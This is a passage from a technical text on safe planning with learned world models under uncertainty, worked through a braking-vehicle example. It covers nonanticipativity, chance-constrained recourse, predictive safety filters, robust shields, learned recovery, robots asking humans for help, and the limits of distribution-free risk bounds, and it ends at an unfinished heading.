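A planner could appear to lower the average cost from 8.5 to 8.2 by solving each imagined future separately. It would start braking 8 m from the wall if the floor is dry and 10 m from it if the floor is slippery. The vehicle can't carry out this plan, because at 10 m it doesn't yet know which floor it is on. The plan violates what Shapiro (2013), in *Stochastic Programming*, calls the nonanticipativity constraint, which lets a decision depend only on what the agent has observed so far. The vehicle must therefore choose one braking distance for both floors, and only its use of the emergency brake may differ.

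A world-model planner breaks this rule if it draws several futures, optimises a separate action sequence for each, and averages their costs. The average is too low because each sequence is optimised using knowledge that the agent won't have.

The figure of 8.2 shows the value of early information. If a reliable brake test at 20 m carries a penalty of less than 0.3 points, testing first is better than relying on the emergency brake.

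With more than two stages, the planner needs a policy, a rule that gives a decision for every possible history of observations. In principle, it can compute the best policy backwards from the last step:

$$Q_t(s_t)\;=\;\min_a\;\mathbb E\big[\,c(s_t,a,\xi_t)+Q_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\,\big].$$

At each step, the best action $a$ minimises the immediate cost plus the expected cost of continuing optimally from the next state. The state $s_t$ has to contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. The physical state is enough if the random events at different steps are independent. On an unfamiliar floor they aren't, because one slip makes another more likely, so the state also has to include what the vehicle has learned about the floor.

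The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible outcomes per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps, and with ten there are $10^{20}$. Shapiro explains that sampling can solve certain two-stage problems, particularly linear ones with relatively complete recourse, with reasonable computational effort, but that problems with more stages are fundamentally harder.

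Replanning after each observation, as MPC does, is one way to avoid the full calculation. Many MPC planners, however, compare fixed action sequences and don't account for later corrections. With a 1% risk limit, such a planner would have to start braking at 10 m in the two-floor case, even if it could apply the emergency brake when it replanned. Conversely, if an MPC planner assumes it can always correct its plan later, it may let the vehicle get within 7 m of the wall, where no correction is strong enough on the slippery floor.

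Another approach restricts the policy to a simple form. An affine decision rule makes the correction a linear function of the observation plus a constant, $y=Dh+d$, and the planner chooses $D$ and $d$ along with $x$. The restricted problem is still a linear program if the original problem is linear, only $h$ is uncertain, and linear inequalities define the possible values of $h$. The feedback in SLS², the image-based planner of Nath and colleagues, works on the same principle.

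Affine rules can correct more than necessary. Suppose stopping distances range from 7 to 10 m and the vehicle starts braking at 8 m. The best correction is zero for stops of up to 8 m and then one metre for each extra metre. The affine rule $y=\tfrac23(\xi-7)$ is never negative and always large enough, but it applies 0.67 m of emergency braking to an 8 m stop that needs none. Still, an affine rule gives some response to every observation. Shapiro quotes the objection that a policy computed for a finite list of scenarios doesn't specify what to do in any other. On the 11 m floor, the affine rule applies full emergency braking, though the vehicle still hits the wall.

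### Putting a price on violations

A designer can give any problem relatively complete recourse by allowing constraint violations as an additional correction with a very large penalty. The planner then always has a solution.

In Shapiro's newsvendor problem, the price of a shortage determines the risk of one. A company orders stock at a cost of $c$ per unit before it knows the demand, and pays a higher price $b$ for each unit it is short. If unsold stock costs nothing to store, the best order leaves a probability of $c/b$ of running short. The same formula applies to the earlier braking model, with a mean of 8 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the penalty is 1 point for each metre of early braking and 100 points for each metre of overrun, the vehicle starts braking at 9.16 m and has a collision risk of 1%. If the penalty for early braking doubles, perhaps because the trip is urgent,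 the vehicle starts braking at 9.03 m and the risk doubles to 2%, whereas a chance constraint would have kept it at 1%.

Raising the penalty lowers the risk, but Chen and Luedtke note that the penalty needed for high reliability can make the problem ill-conditioned, so that small numerical errors greatly change the solution.

Because a chance constraint ignores the severity of the violations it permits, Liu, Küçükyavuz and Luedtke (2014), in *Decomposition Algorithms for Two-Stage Chance-Constrained Programs*, published in a journal in 2016, combine a limit with a price. They distinguish normal operation, in which ordinary corrections must be enough, from recovery, which allows further actions or relaxes some requirements. For $m$ equally likely scenarios, their planner solves

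$$\min_{x,z}\; c^\top x+\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[(1-z_k)\,f_k(x)+z_k\,\bar f_k(x)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{k=1}^m z_k\le\varepsilon m.$$

The variable $z_k$ is 1 if the planner uses recovery in scenario $k$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty for corrections is $f_k$ in normal operation and $\bar f_k$ in recovery. A scenario can have $z_k=0$ only if a normal correction exists. The last condition limits recovery to a share $\varepsilon$ of the scenarios, and the objective includes the penalties from those scenarios.

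Suppose the vehicle can steer into a soft barrier for a penalty of 50 points. The floor is dry in 90% of stops, and the vehicle needs 10 m to stop in 8% and 11 m in 2%. If it starts braking at 8 m and uses the barrier on the worst floor, the expected penalty is $8+0.08\times5+0.02\times50=9.4$. If it starts at 9 m, the emergency brake can stop it on all three floors, but the expected penalty is 9.5. A planner that only minimizes the expected penalty chooses 8 m and uses the barrier in 2% of stops. If the barrier may be used in at most 1% of stops, the vehicle must start braking at 9 m.

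The planner can also use recovery when it isn't necessary. In the model of Liu and colleagues, recovery never has a higher cost than normal operation, because it permits all the normal corrections as well as the extra ones. There is therefore always an optimal plan that uses the full allowance. If steering into the barrier added only 3 points of cost, the vehicle would sometimes do so even though the emergency brake would have worked. To make later decisions match the plan, their agent switches to recovery if no normal correction exists or if the lowest-cost one exceeds a threshold. A designer who wants recovery only as a last resort has to give the extra actions a higher cost than any normal correction.

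Probability limits also complicate replanning. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) notes that a policy that is optimal at the start of an ordinary multistage problem remains optimal later. A probability constraint on the final state can remove this property if the policy depends only on the usual state. The paper restores it by adding state and control variables. An MPC planner that gives each new plan a fresh risk allowance could instead use an extra state variable to track how much of the run's total allowance remains.

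### Learning more or needing to know less

Some actions can't be corrected afterward. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot agent that learns a simulator from its own experiments. In one task, balloons burst if they rise to the ceiling. The full agent succeeded in all five runs, but a version without explicit support for uncertainty burst the balloon in two of five. In one run, that version relied on a predicted clearance of 15 mm even though its earlier predictions had been wrong by more than that. The full agent used past errors to reject small margins. Five runs per version are too few to measure the difference well.

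An agent can also lose its recourse gradually, by using up the resources it needs for a correction. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) describes a rescue robot in a mine with 14% of its battery left. Its readings could indicate either methane or smoke. It can spend 6% on a gas analysis or 6% on forcing open the ventilation doors, but if it does both it won't reach the surface. The analysis would show which one is present. Opening the doors would clear the shaft in either case, so the robot could leave without finding out.

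Guo and Wang call the first option distinguishing and the second homogenising. Homogenising means reaching a state where one continuation is acceptable under every remaining explanation. The braking vehicle can do this by slowing down early. At half speed, with the same braking force, it stops in a quarter of the distance. It needs 2 m on the dry floor and 2.5 m on the slippery one, so starting to brake at 3 m is safe on both. It is also safe on the floor that the model omitted, where the stopping distance falls from 11 m to 2.75 m.

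Homogenising reduces the amount of evidence that the agent needs. Let $\delta$ be the permitted failure probability, and let $g$ be the probability that the agent ends in a state where two given explanations share an acceptable continuation. Guo and Wang prove that the expected evidence separating the two, measured by KL divergence, must be at least

$$\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta-g,\;\delta),\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

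and that the requirement falls to zero once $g\ge1-2\delta$. With $\delta=10\%$, the agent needs at least 1.76 nats if it can't homogenise, 0.51 nats if $g=0.4$, and none if $g=0.8$. In the earlier example with normal stopping distances, one test stop on a familiar floor gives 0.82 nats of evidence against the unfamiliar floor. The vehicle therefore needs at least 2.1 test stops on average without homogenising, and 0.6 with $g=0.4$. These are lower bounds, and the actual number may be higher.

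If every test has a definite result, the agent can calculate the smallest supply of resources that is sure to be enough. Let $C$ be the set of explanations that are still possible and $v$ the current state. The required supply is

$$B(C,v)=\min\Big\{\min_{d}\,r(v,d),\;\;\min_a\max_o\big[c(v,a,o)+B(C_o,v_o)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the lowest cost of any continuation $d$ that is acceptable under all the explanations in $C$. The second is the cost of an action $a$ plus the remaining cost after its worst possible result $o$. This is multistage recourse with the worst case in place of the average.

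### A failure budget for every explanation

Guo and Wang propose Risk-Budgeted Compatibility Planning (RBCP) for tests with uncertain results. It keeps a set of explanations that contains the true one with a chosen probability and searches a limited number of steps ahead. It picks the plan with the highest worst-case chance of success among those whose estimated failure probability is within the budget under every explanation in the set. If no plan qualifies, it uses a fallback already certified as acceptable under all the explanations. If there is no such fallback, it takes the least risky continuation, which may exceed the budget.

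A failure budget that applies under each plausible explanation is stricter than a limit on the average failure probability. If the vehicle starts braking at 8 m and has no emergency brake, it hits the wall in 10% of all stops, which would satisfy an average limit of 10%. But it hits the wall every time on the slippery floor, so RBCP would reject the plan as long as that floor remained plausible. With an emergency brake that fails one time in ten, the failure probability is 10% on the slippery floor and zero on the dry one, so the plan just meets a 10% budget.

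Guo and Wang tested RBCP with this 10% budget on two simulated tasks: restoring a network of computer services after an unknown fault, and steering a damaged robot through a grid. They ran each task with and without random losses of resources, which gave four settings. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by its success under the least favourable fault, combined over seven levels of starting resources. RBCP stayed within the budget in all four settings. It scored 0.16 to 0.35 higher than the best competing method that also stayed within the budget in three settings, but less than 0.01 higher in the fourth.

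A planner that combined success and failure in one weighted score had the highest raw success on the grid task with random losses, at 0.91, but its failure rate under the worst fault was 32%, more than three times the budget. Methods that focused on diagnosis also exceeded the budget when resources could disappear at random, with worst-case failure rates of 25% to 40%, because they used up resources they needed for recovery.

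Removing the homogenising actions lowered RBCP's score by 0.12 to 0.34. Replacing them with equal-cost actions that left the faults incompatible lowered it by the same amount, so the benefit didn't come from having more actions. Forcing the planner to use one continuation for all faults, instead of adapting it to the agent's observations, lowered the score by 0.08 to 0.19. Without the certified fallback, the worst-case failure rate rose to between 36% and 63%.

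Guo and Wang built both tasks so that some actions make the faults compatible, but real systems may have no such action. RBCP also needs lists of possible faults and continuations, and estimates of how each continuation would turn out under each fault. If those estimates are sound, RBCP guarantees that the probability of failure is at most the estimated risk for the listed faults plus the chance that the true fault is outside the plausible set. If the estimates came from a world model trained without records of open ventilation doors, RBCP could certify an exit that is still full of gas.

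## Which fallbacks still work when the model fails?

A planner may reject every plan it finds and still have to act. A fallback is a safe action or controller for this situation, such as stopping, returning to a known safe region or asking a person. Younger's planner had no fallback, and when it rejected every plan, it followed one that its own model predicted would break the limit. But many fallbacks use the same world model as the planner, either to choose the safe action or to decide when to take it, so a faulty model can disable them when they are needed.

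### A backup plan for every step

A predictive safety filter allows an action only if a safe way to continue remains afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed one that works with any controller. When the controller proposes an action $u_L$ in state $x$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_L-u_0\|\quad\text{with}\quad x_0=x,\;\;x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\;x_i\in\mathbb X,\;\;x_N\in\mathcal S.$$

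Here $f$ is the model and $\mathbb X$ contains the states within the safety limit. The terminal safe set $\mathcal S$ contains states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the braking vehicle, these are the states where it is stopped clear of the wall. If the proposed action can begin a plan that ends in $\mathcal S$, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest action that can begin such a plan.

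The safety argument is an induction. Suppose the filter has found a safe plan of $N$ actions and the system executes the first. If the model is right, the remaining $N-1$ actions are a safe plan from the new state. The filter then looks for a new $N$-action plan and, if it finds none, follows the rest of the old one. After at most $N$ steps without a new plan, the system is in the terminal safe set, and the known controller takes over. One safe plan at the start therefore guarantees a safe option at every later step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.

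Model error breaks the induction because the rest of the old plan was based on a different state or response. Suppose the vehicle moves half a metre per step and the model predicts that it can stop in 8 m. At 8.5 m from the wall, the filter lets the vehicle continue because it will still have 8 m to stop after the next step. At 8 m, the filter brakes. But on the unfamiliar floor, stopping typically takes 9 m. The vehicle needed to start braking 9 m from the wall, and the filter let it continue because the backup plan still appeared safe.

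Wabersich and Zeilinger leave room for errors by tightening the limits more for later steps of the plan. At step $i$, the filter removes the fraction

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}}$$

from each limit. The designer chooses $\epsilon$, and $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1, is lower for systems in which feedback corrects deviations faster. They prove that for every $\epsilon$ there is some size of model error below which the filter keeps the system safe with the required probability, as long as a first plan exists. The proof gives no figure for that size. They suggest finding one by simulation, with models drawn from the learned distribution, but such a test leaves out any floor that the distribution doesn't cover.

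Their one experiment used a simulated pendulum that a learning controller had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. In the terminal safe set, the pendulum hung almost still within 30° of the bottom, where it needs no control. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, the limits were 38% tighter by the end of the 20-step plan. The controller learned the swing in eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved.

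Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor departures from the model's assumptions can make a safety filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This can help a system that has crossed a limit and has room to return. It can't undo a collision, and it still relies on the model to plan the recovery.

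The error bound is harder to obtain for neural world models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) built a filter called UPSi on an ensemble of networks. UPSi accepts a plan only where the ensemble is certain, and it measures certainty as the share of the predicted variance that comes from random scatter rather than disagreement between the networks. In the earlier example of five networks, with 0.5 m of scatter and 0.94 m of disagreement, this share is 0.22, far below the paper's thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9. Like UNISafe's score, this measure misses errors that all the networks share.

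On three simulated tasks, UPSi led to fewer violations during training than XMPSC, an earlier filter that also used neural networks, while the agents earned similar returns. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, UPSi found no plan at 0.75% of training steps, compared with 7.15% for XMPSC. At those steps it followed the rest of its last good plan. If that plan ran out, it executed the learning agent's action unchecked. It couldn't rely on the original safe controller, because the terminal set had grown to include states where that controller might not work. For these tests, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the method in ways that void its formal guarantee. On the drone task, each search took 10 to 26 seconds on average, far too slow for flight.

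### Two plans with the same first action

The backup plan in a predictive filter normally assumes the same model as the main plan. Contingency planning removes this weakness by preparing the backup under a different model:

$$\min\;J(u^A)\quad\text{with}\quad u^A\text{ safe under }f_A,\;\;u^B\text{ safe under }f_B,\;\;u^A_0=u^B_0.$$

Plan $A$ is the preferred plan, and $J$ is its cost. Plan $B$ only has to be safe. Both plans start with the same action because the system has to take it before it can determine which model is right. After that, the plans may differ.

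Suppose a stop takes 8 m under model $A$ and 11 m under model $B$, and the vehicle again covers half a metre per step. At 11.5 m from the wall, it can keep its speed, because under plan $B$ it can still start braking at 11 m. At 11 m, plan $B$ must start with braking, so plan $A$ must too. If the wheels grip, the vehicle can rule out model $B$, release the brakes and drive on, having lost only a little speed. If they slip, it keeps braking, as plan $B$ requires.

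Model $B$ can be a deliberately pessimistic assumption about friction rather than learned from data, so that an error in the learned model doesn't affect the backup. The backup is still reliable only under the conditions that model $B$ covers. On a floor where stopping takes 14 m, for example, braking with 11 m left is too late.

### Shields with a violation budget

For systems with a finite list of states and actions, a safety filter, called a shield in reinforcement learning, can track risk exactly. Most shields require known transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown probability with an interval estimated from samples and designs the shield for the worst probabilities in those intervals.

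The shield begins with a bound $\beta(s)$ for every state $s$. This is an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from there and the true probabilities are the worst that the intervals allow. In a state that already breaks the rule, $\beta$ is 1. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to its risk level. For each action $a$, it divides its current budget $y$ among the possible next states $s'$, subject to

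$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\;\le\;y,\qquad v(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains every distribution that fits the intervals, and $v(s')$ is the budget the agent will have in $s'$. The left condition stops the expected budget from growing, and the right condition leaves enough budget in every next state for at least one permitted continuation. This is the same induction as in the predictive filter, but it uses probabilities instead of certainties.

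Suppose the vehicle has a risk budget of 5% and is considering a route with a slippery patch. The probability of hitting the patch is at most 10%, and from there even the safest driving has a 30% risk. The patch uses up $0.1\times0.3=3\%$ of risk, so the shield allows the route. If the vehicle misses the patch, its remaining budget is $0.02/0.9$, or 2.2%. With fewer samples, the upper limit on the probability of hitting the patch might be 20%, which would use up 6% and rule out always taking the route. The vehicle could still take it five times in six and a risk-free route otherwise, because the shield limits the average risk over a random choice of actions.

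Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy the shield permits meets the risk level. Under further conditions, the shield also permits a policy that does nearly as well as the best one that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. As samples accumulate, the intervals shrink and the shield restricts the agent less.

The intervals together have to hold with 95% confidence, so each one gets only a tiny share of the permitted error. One test environment, a 15 by 15 grid with five actions, has 253,125 conceivable transitions. If a particular transition never occurs in 1,000 samples, its probability could still be as high as 1.6%. The limit falls to 0.08% after 20,000 samples but never reaches zero, so sampling alone can't show that an accident is impossible. The designer therefore has to know in advance which transitions are possible,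 or assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If that minimum is 1%, the shield may leave out a fatal transition whose real probability is 0.1%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shield, which allows for error in the estimated probabilities, with one that treats them as exact. They tested both on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. With small and moderate samples, the shield that treated the estimates as exact earned high rewards but often failed to meet the required risk level. The robust shields met it with one exception, but earned lower rewards when data were scarce. The exception was a Pacman version with unreliable controls, where the smallest samples left the intervals around the estimates so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

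These tests were lenient because four of the six rules permitted a violation in up to half of all runs. The strictest rule allowed violations in 1% of runs, but each evaluation had 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to confirm that limit. Even if all 45 runs were safe, the true violation rate could still be 6%.

The method also needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. On the grid, that meant 22.5 million samples, 20,000 for each of 1,125 state-action pairs. Pacman was manageable because the shield ignored the coins, which left 4,624 states. A neural world model with hundreds of continuous dimensions has no finite list of states to sample, so a designer would first have to find a small set of discrete states that captures everything relevant to safety.

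If the agent proposes an action that would exceed the budget, the shield replaces it with one that it calculated in advance to be safe, using the same intervals. Both the check and the replacement may be wrong on a type of floor that wasn't sampled.

### Learned recovery

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) is more flexible and needs neither a list of states nor known dynamics. One policy pursues the task, while a network called a safety critic estimates the risk, $Q$, that each proposed action will lead to a violation. If $Q$ exceeds a threshold, a second policy, the recovery policy, acts instead. The critic learns from recorded violations and later experience. Like ConstrainedZero's estimate, $Q$ combines the risk of a violation now with the risk of one later, and it discounts later violations. In simulation, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2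 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real robot that had to avoid obstacles, the ratio was three times as high.

The recovery policy learns by minimising $Q$, the critic's risk estimate, so an error in the critic can affect both the alarm and the response. If the critic wrongly rates a wet floor as safe, it raises no alarm there. If something else triggers the alarm, the recovery policy may steer the vehicle onto the wet floor. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that the protection holds if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk.

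### Asking a person

A robot can fall back on asking a person, who can know things that no part of the robot has learned. It should ask often enough to prevent mistakes but not so often that it becomes useless. KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written instructions, uses conformal prediction to set this balance (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023, *Robots That Ask For Help*). A language model generates four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence score to each option. To set a threshold, Ren and colleagues collect 400 scenarios with known correct answers and use the model's confidence in those answers. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option above the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

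Suppose a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model's confidences in the two options are 0.6 and 0.3, the robot asks which bowl to use, because both exceed the threshold. If the confidence for the plastic bowl is 0.9, it goes ahead. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. With 99% confidence in the calibration set, the robot completes at least the chosen share of new tasks. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

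The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model might give 0.9 to the metal bowl, and the robot would act without asking and start a fire. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. If the kept options leave out the right one in 5% of tasks, the robot asks in 40%, and the person answers wrongly in 5% of those cases, up to 7% of tasks fail. A person who sees only the robot's list of options may also share its errors, such as when its camera system has mistaken metal for plastic.

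Asking a person also takes time. A vehicle moving at 4 m/s covers 20 m if the person takes five seconds to answer, so it needs another fallback, such as slowing down or stopping, to stay safe while it waits.

### How much risk remains?

A fallback helps only if something triggers it. Let $u$ be the share of episodes that leave familiar conditions, $d$ the share of these that a monitor catches, and $f$ the probability that the fallback then succeeds. If every missed case ends in a violation and familiar episodes are safe, the remaining risk is

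$$u\,\big[(1-d)+d\,(1-f)\big].$$

Suppose 5% of episodes leave familiar conditions, the monitor catches 90% of them, and the fallback succeeds 95% of the time. Missed cases then contribute 0.5% to the risk and failed fallbacks 0.225%, for a total of about 0.7%, compared with 5% without any protection.

| Monitor catches | Fallback succeeds | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.5% |
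| 50% | 95% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.8% |

Even a perfect fallback lowers the risk only to 0.5%, because it does nothing when the monitor misses a failure. The monitor's 90% detection rate matters more and is less reliable, because designers usually measure it on disturbances that someone thought to test. If unfamiliar conditions cut detection to 50%, the risk rises to 2.6% with the same fallback.

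The same conditions can also weaken the fallback. If the fallback plans its escape with the faulty model and succeeds only half the time, 3.8% of episodes end in a violation, which is three-quarters of the rate without any protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault makes several protections fail at once. For example, if the model's training data included no wet floors, the planner can choose a route across one, the monitor can fail to raise an alarm, and the fallback can then miscalculate the emergency stop.

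Adding a second monitor doesn't help if it misses the same cases as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases independently miss only 1% together, which lowers the risk from 0.7% to 0.3%. If both read the same internal state of the same world model, they may miss the same 10%, leaving the risk at 0.7%. Wang and colleagues warn about this in systems where one model both predicts the future and evaluates the agent's behaviour, because the two functions share representations and data.

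To find realistic values of $d$ and $f$, a designer has to test the monitor and the fallback together under conditions left out of the model's training. The same test should also measure false alarms. If the monitor triggers the fallback in 5% of familiar episodes, and the fallback causes a violation in 5% of those, the total risk rises by another 0.24 percentage points.

### Where can the system safely end up?

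A sound fallback must be reachable in time, work without the degraded model, and end in a safe state. The time needed includes the delay in detecting that the model has failed. If detection takes half a second at 4 m/s, a vehicle that needs 11 m to stop must be at least 13 m from a wall when the model fails. A backup plan already in memory is available immediately, but a ten-second search for a new plan would finish too late.

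The simplest fallback that doesn't depend on the learned model is a fixed rule, such as braking whenever a distance sensor reads 15 m, the engineers' limit from the earlier example. The rule needs a working sensor, working brakes and a correct distance limit, but no prediction from the world model. However, it wastes time on every dry floor. Switching it on only after an alarm to save that time would make it depend on the monitor again.

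Standing still is usually a safe end state for the vehicle, but not for an aeroplane, which needs airspeed to stay up. An aeroplane can circle, but only while it has enough fuel left to reach a runway. With fuel for 45 minutes and a runway 20 minutes away, it can circle for at most 25 minutes, even with no reserve. No state in the air belongs in a terminal safe set, because the fuel always runs down. The fallback has to continue until landing, flown by a pilot or a separate autopilot that doesn't need the learned model.

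Stopping also fails halfway through a surgical operation. If a robot halts just after cutting an artery, the patient continues to bleed, so the terminal safe set has to be defined over the patient's state as well as the robot's. A filter for this task should permit the cut only if a clamp is already in place or a surgeon is ready to take over, because after the cut it may be too late to arrange either.

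## What can no bound of this kind rule out?

Suppose the vehicle's records contain only stops on familiar floors, and the next room has a floor it has never driven on. This may be the unfamiliar floor from the earlier examples, where stops take about 9 m, or it may be an oily floor, where every stop takes about 40 m. The familiar floors are the same in both cases, so the records are equally likely in both, and any method that uses only the records must give the same braking distance for both. If that distance is 11.33 m, the vehicle hits the wall in 1% of stops on the floor from the earlier examples and in practically all stops on the oily one.

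The argument applies to every method. Let $A$ and $B$ be two environments that agree wherever there are data, with true risks $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $U(D)$ be the upper bound on risk that a method computes from the data $D$. If the method is valid in every environment with confidence $1-\delta$, then

$$P_A\big(U(D)\ge R_B\big)\;=\;P_B\big(U(D)\ge R_B\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The two probabilities are equal because the data have the same distribution in both environments. If a collision is certain in $B$, the method must therefore report a risk of 100% in $A$ too, with probability at least $1-\delta$. More records from familiar floors or a better network wouldn't change this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same result for supervised learning. If nothing restricts the answers in a region without data, no learner can guarantee a low error on every problem that fits the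 data.

A useful bound away from the data therefore needs an assumption that the data can't verify. The Lipschitz constants and Gaussian-process length scales of earlier sections are such assumptions. *DexDICE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recorded demonstrations, proves that an idealised version of its policy never enters the region outside the safe demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that this implies safety in the environment only under a further assumption, without which the guarantee covers only agreement with the demonstrations.

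Some plausible assumptions are too weak to guarantee that what is learned in one setting will work in another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem showing that this can fail even when the same law links inputs to outcomes in both settings and some available model fits both well. In the braking example, one formula might give the right stopping distance for every slipperiness reading, but records from one end of the scale aren't enough to identify it.

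Physical knowledge can supply information missing from the records. For example, the engineers' limit of 15 m for a stop on any floor would rule out the oily floor. A few slow test stops in the new room would also rule it out, though the tests would carry some risk. Alternatively, the operator can keep the vehicle out of rooms where nobody has tested it.

### How far can a planner move from its data?

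When the planner only changes how often it meets each situation, the old risk still limits the new one. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the densities of situations and actions in the data and under the new plan, and let $w=p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$. If each situation and action remains as dangerous as before,

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{violation})\;\le\;w_{\max}\,P_{\text{old}}(\text{violation}).$$

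The worst case is that every old violation happened where the ratio is largest. In an earlier example, 2% of calibration stops were on the unfamiliar floor and the overall collision risk was 1%. A route that raises the unfamiliar floor's share of stops to 20% has a largest ratio of 10, so the risk is at most 10%, and the actual risk was about 7%. If every stop is on the unfamiliar floor, the ratio is 50, so the bound is 50%, and the actual risk is 35%.

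The ratio is infinite where the data had zero probability. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) handles this case with a separate term for the share of new cases outside the old range. For violations, that term adds the whole share to the bound, because every one of those cases could be a violation. If 5% of stops are on a floor that never appears in the records, a 1% risk becomes a bound of about 6%. To get back near 1%, the designer has to keep the vehicle off that floor almost entirely or collect records there.

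The ratios for single actions multiply over a long plan. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls this problem the curse of horizon. If the recorded controller chose between two actions with equal probability and a new plan fixes every choice, the ratio is 2 for one action and 128 for seven. Even a 1% risk in the old runs then gives an upper bound of 128% for the new plan, which is useless. Only about one recorded run in a million would match a given plan for 20 steps.

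This growth is partly avoidable. If the system returns to the same state after each step, it takes little data to estimate how dangerous each action is there, whatever came before. A method that compares how often the old and new runs visit each state and action then only has to allow for a ratio of 2, however long the plan is. If the old runs averaged 0.01 violating steps, the new ones average at most 0.02. This works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

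A controller that always does the same thing in a given state leaves no data on the alternatives. Jiang and Xie point out that systems making one-off choices often include a little random exploration for this reason. If 5% of a controller's actions are random choices among five options, each option has a probability of at least 1%, and the ratio per action is at most 100. A random action near a wall could cause the accident that the data should help prevent, so it is better to collect such data in open space.

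### A safe average with a dangerous part

A bound on average risk can also hold when the risk is high in some situations that appear in the data. Suppose the vehicle makes 10,000 stops, 200 on a bad floor where half of all stops end in a collision and 9,800 on floors where none do. The 100 collisions give an average risk of 1%, which satisfies a 1% bound, but a vehicle that works only on the bad floor has a risk of 50% per stop.

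Conformal prediction provides marginal coverage, a guarantee that averages over situations. Users want conditional coverage, which holds in the particular situation at hand. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. The average error rate of 5% is of little use to either group.

No method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves this for situations described by a continuous quantity, such as a slipperiness reading, and Vovk proved a version of the same result. However many stops the records contain, there are gaps between the readings, and stops in a narrow enough band of readings could be any length while the records look the same. A method that guarantees a 1% risk at every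 reading, whatever the distribution, has to allow for such a band almost everywhere. At almost every reading, its prediction interval is therefore infinitely long with probability at least 99%. This is the same argument as the one about two environments, applied to differences too small for the data to resolve.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, one that holds for every group making up at least a share $\delta$ of situations. One way to achieve this is to keep the average risk at or below $\alpha\delta$. No such group can then have a risk above $\alpha$, because its violations alone would push the average above $\alpha\delta$. To limit the risk to 1% in every group of 2% or more, this method needs an average risk of at most 0.02%. Conformal prediction then needs 4,999 calibration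 stops for a finite bound, instead of the 99 needed for a 1% average risk.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method without distributional assumptions can do essentially better than this. In the example where 2% of stops are on the unfamiliar floor, the vehicle would have to brake 11.33 m from the wall on every floor, compared with 9.38 m for a 1% average.

The designer can do better by defining the groups in advance. If a sensor identifies the floor, the designer can calibrate separately for each floor type, and the vehicle can brake at about 9.2 m on familiar floors and 11.5 m on the unfamiliar one. Collecting the necessary 99 stops on a floor that accounts for 2% of traffic would take about 4,950 ordinary stops, so testing on that floor deliberately is much quicker.

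The groups can overlap, but there can't be too many kinds. Barber and colleagues give a method that covers, for example, every ball-shaped neighbourhood of situations above a certain size. It needs more data as the number of dimensions grows. For a world model with 512 numbers in its internal state and neighbourhoods of at least 2%, their condition requires many more than six million calibration cases, ignoring an unspecified constant.

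*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another partial way around the impossibility, which is to weight situations by a chosen function and require the right coverage under that weighting. Giving slippery floors more weight makes the guarantee depend more on what happens there. Lei and Wasserman also show that their intervals approach conditional coverage as data accumulate, if the distribution is smooth enough. These remedies all require the designer to know something about which situations matter or how outcomes vary between them.

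### What a clean test record supports

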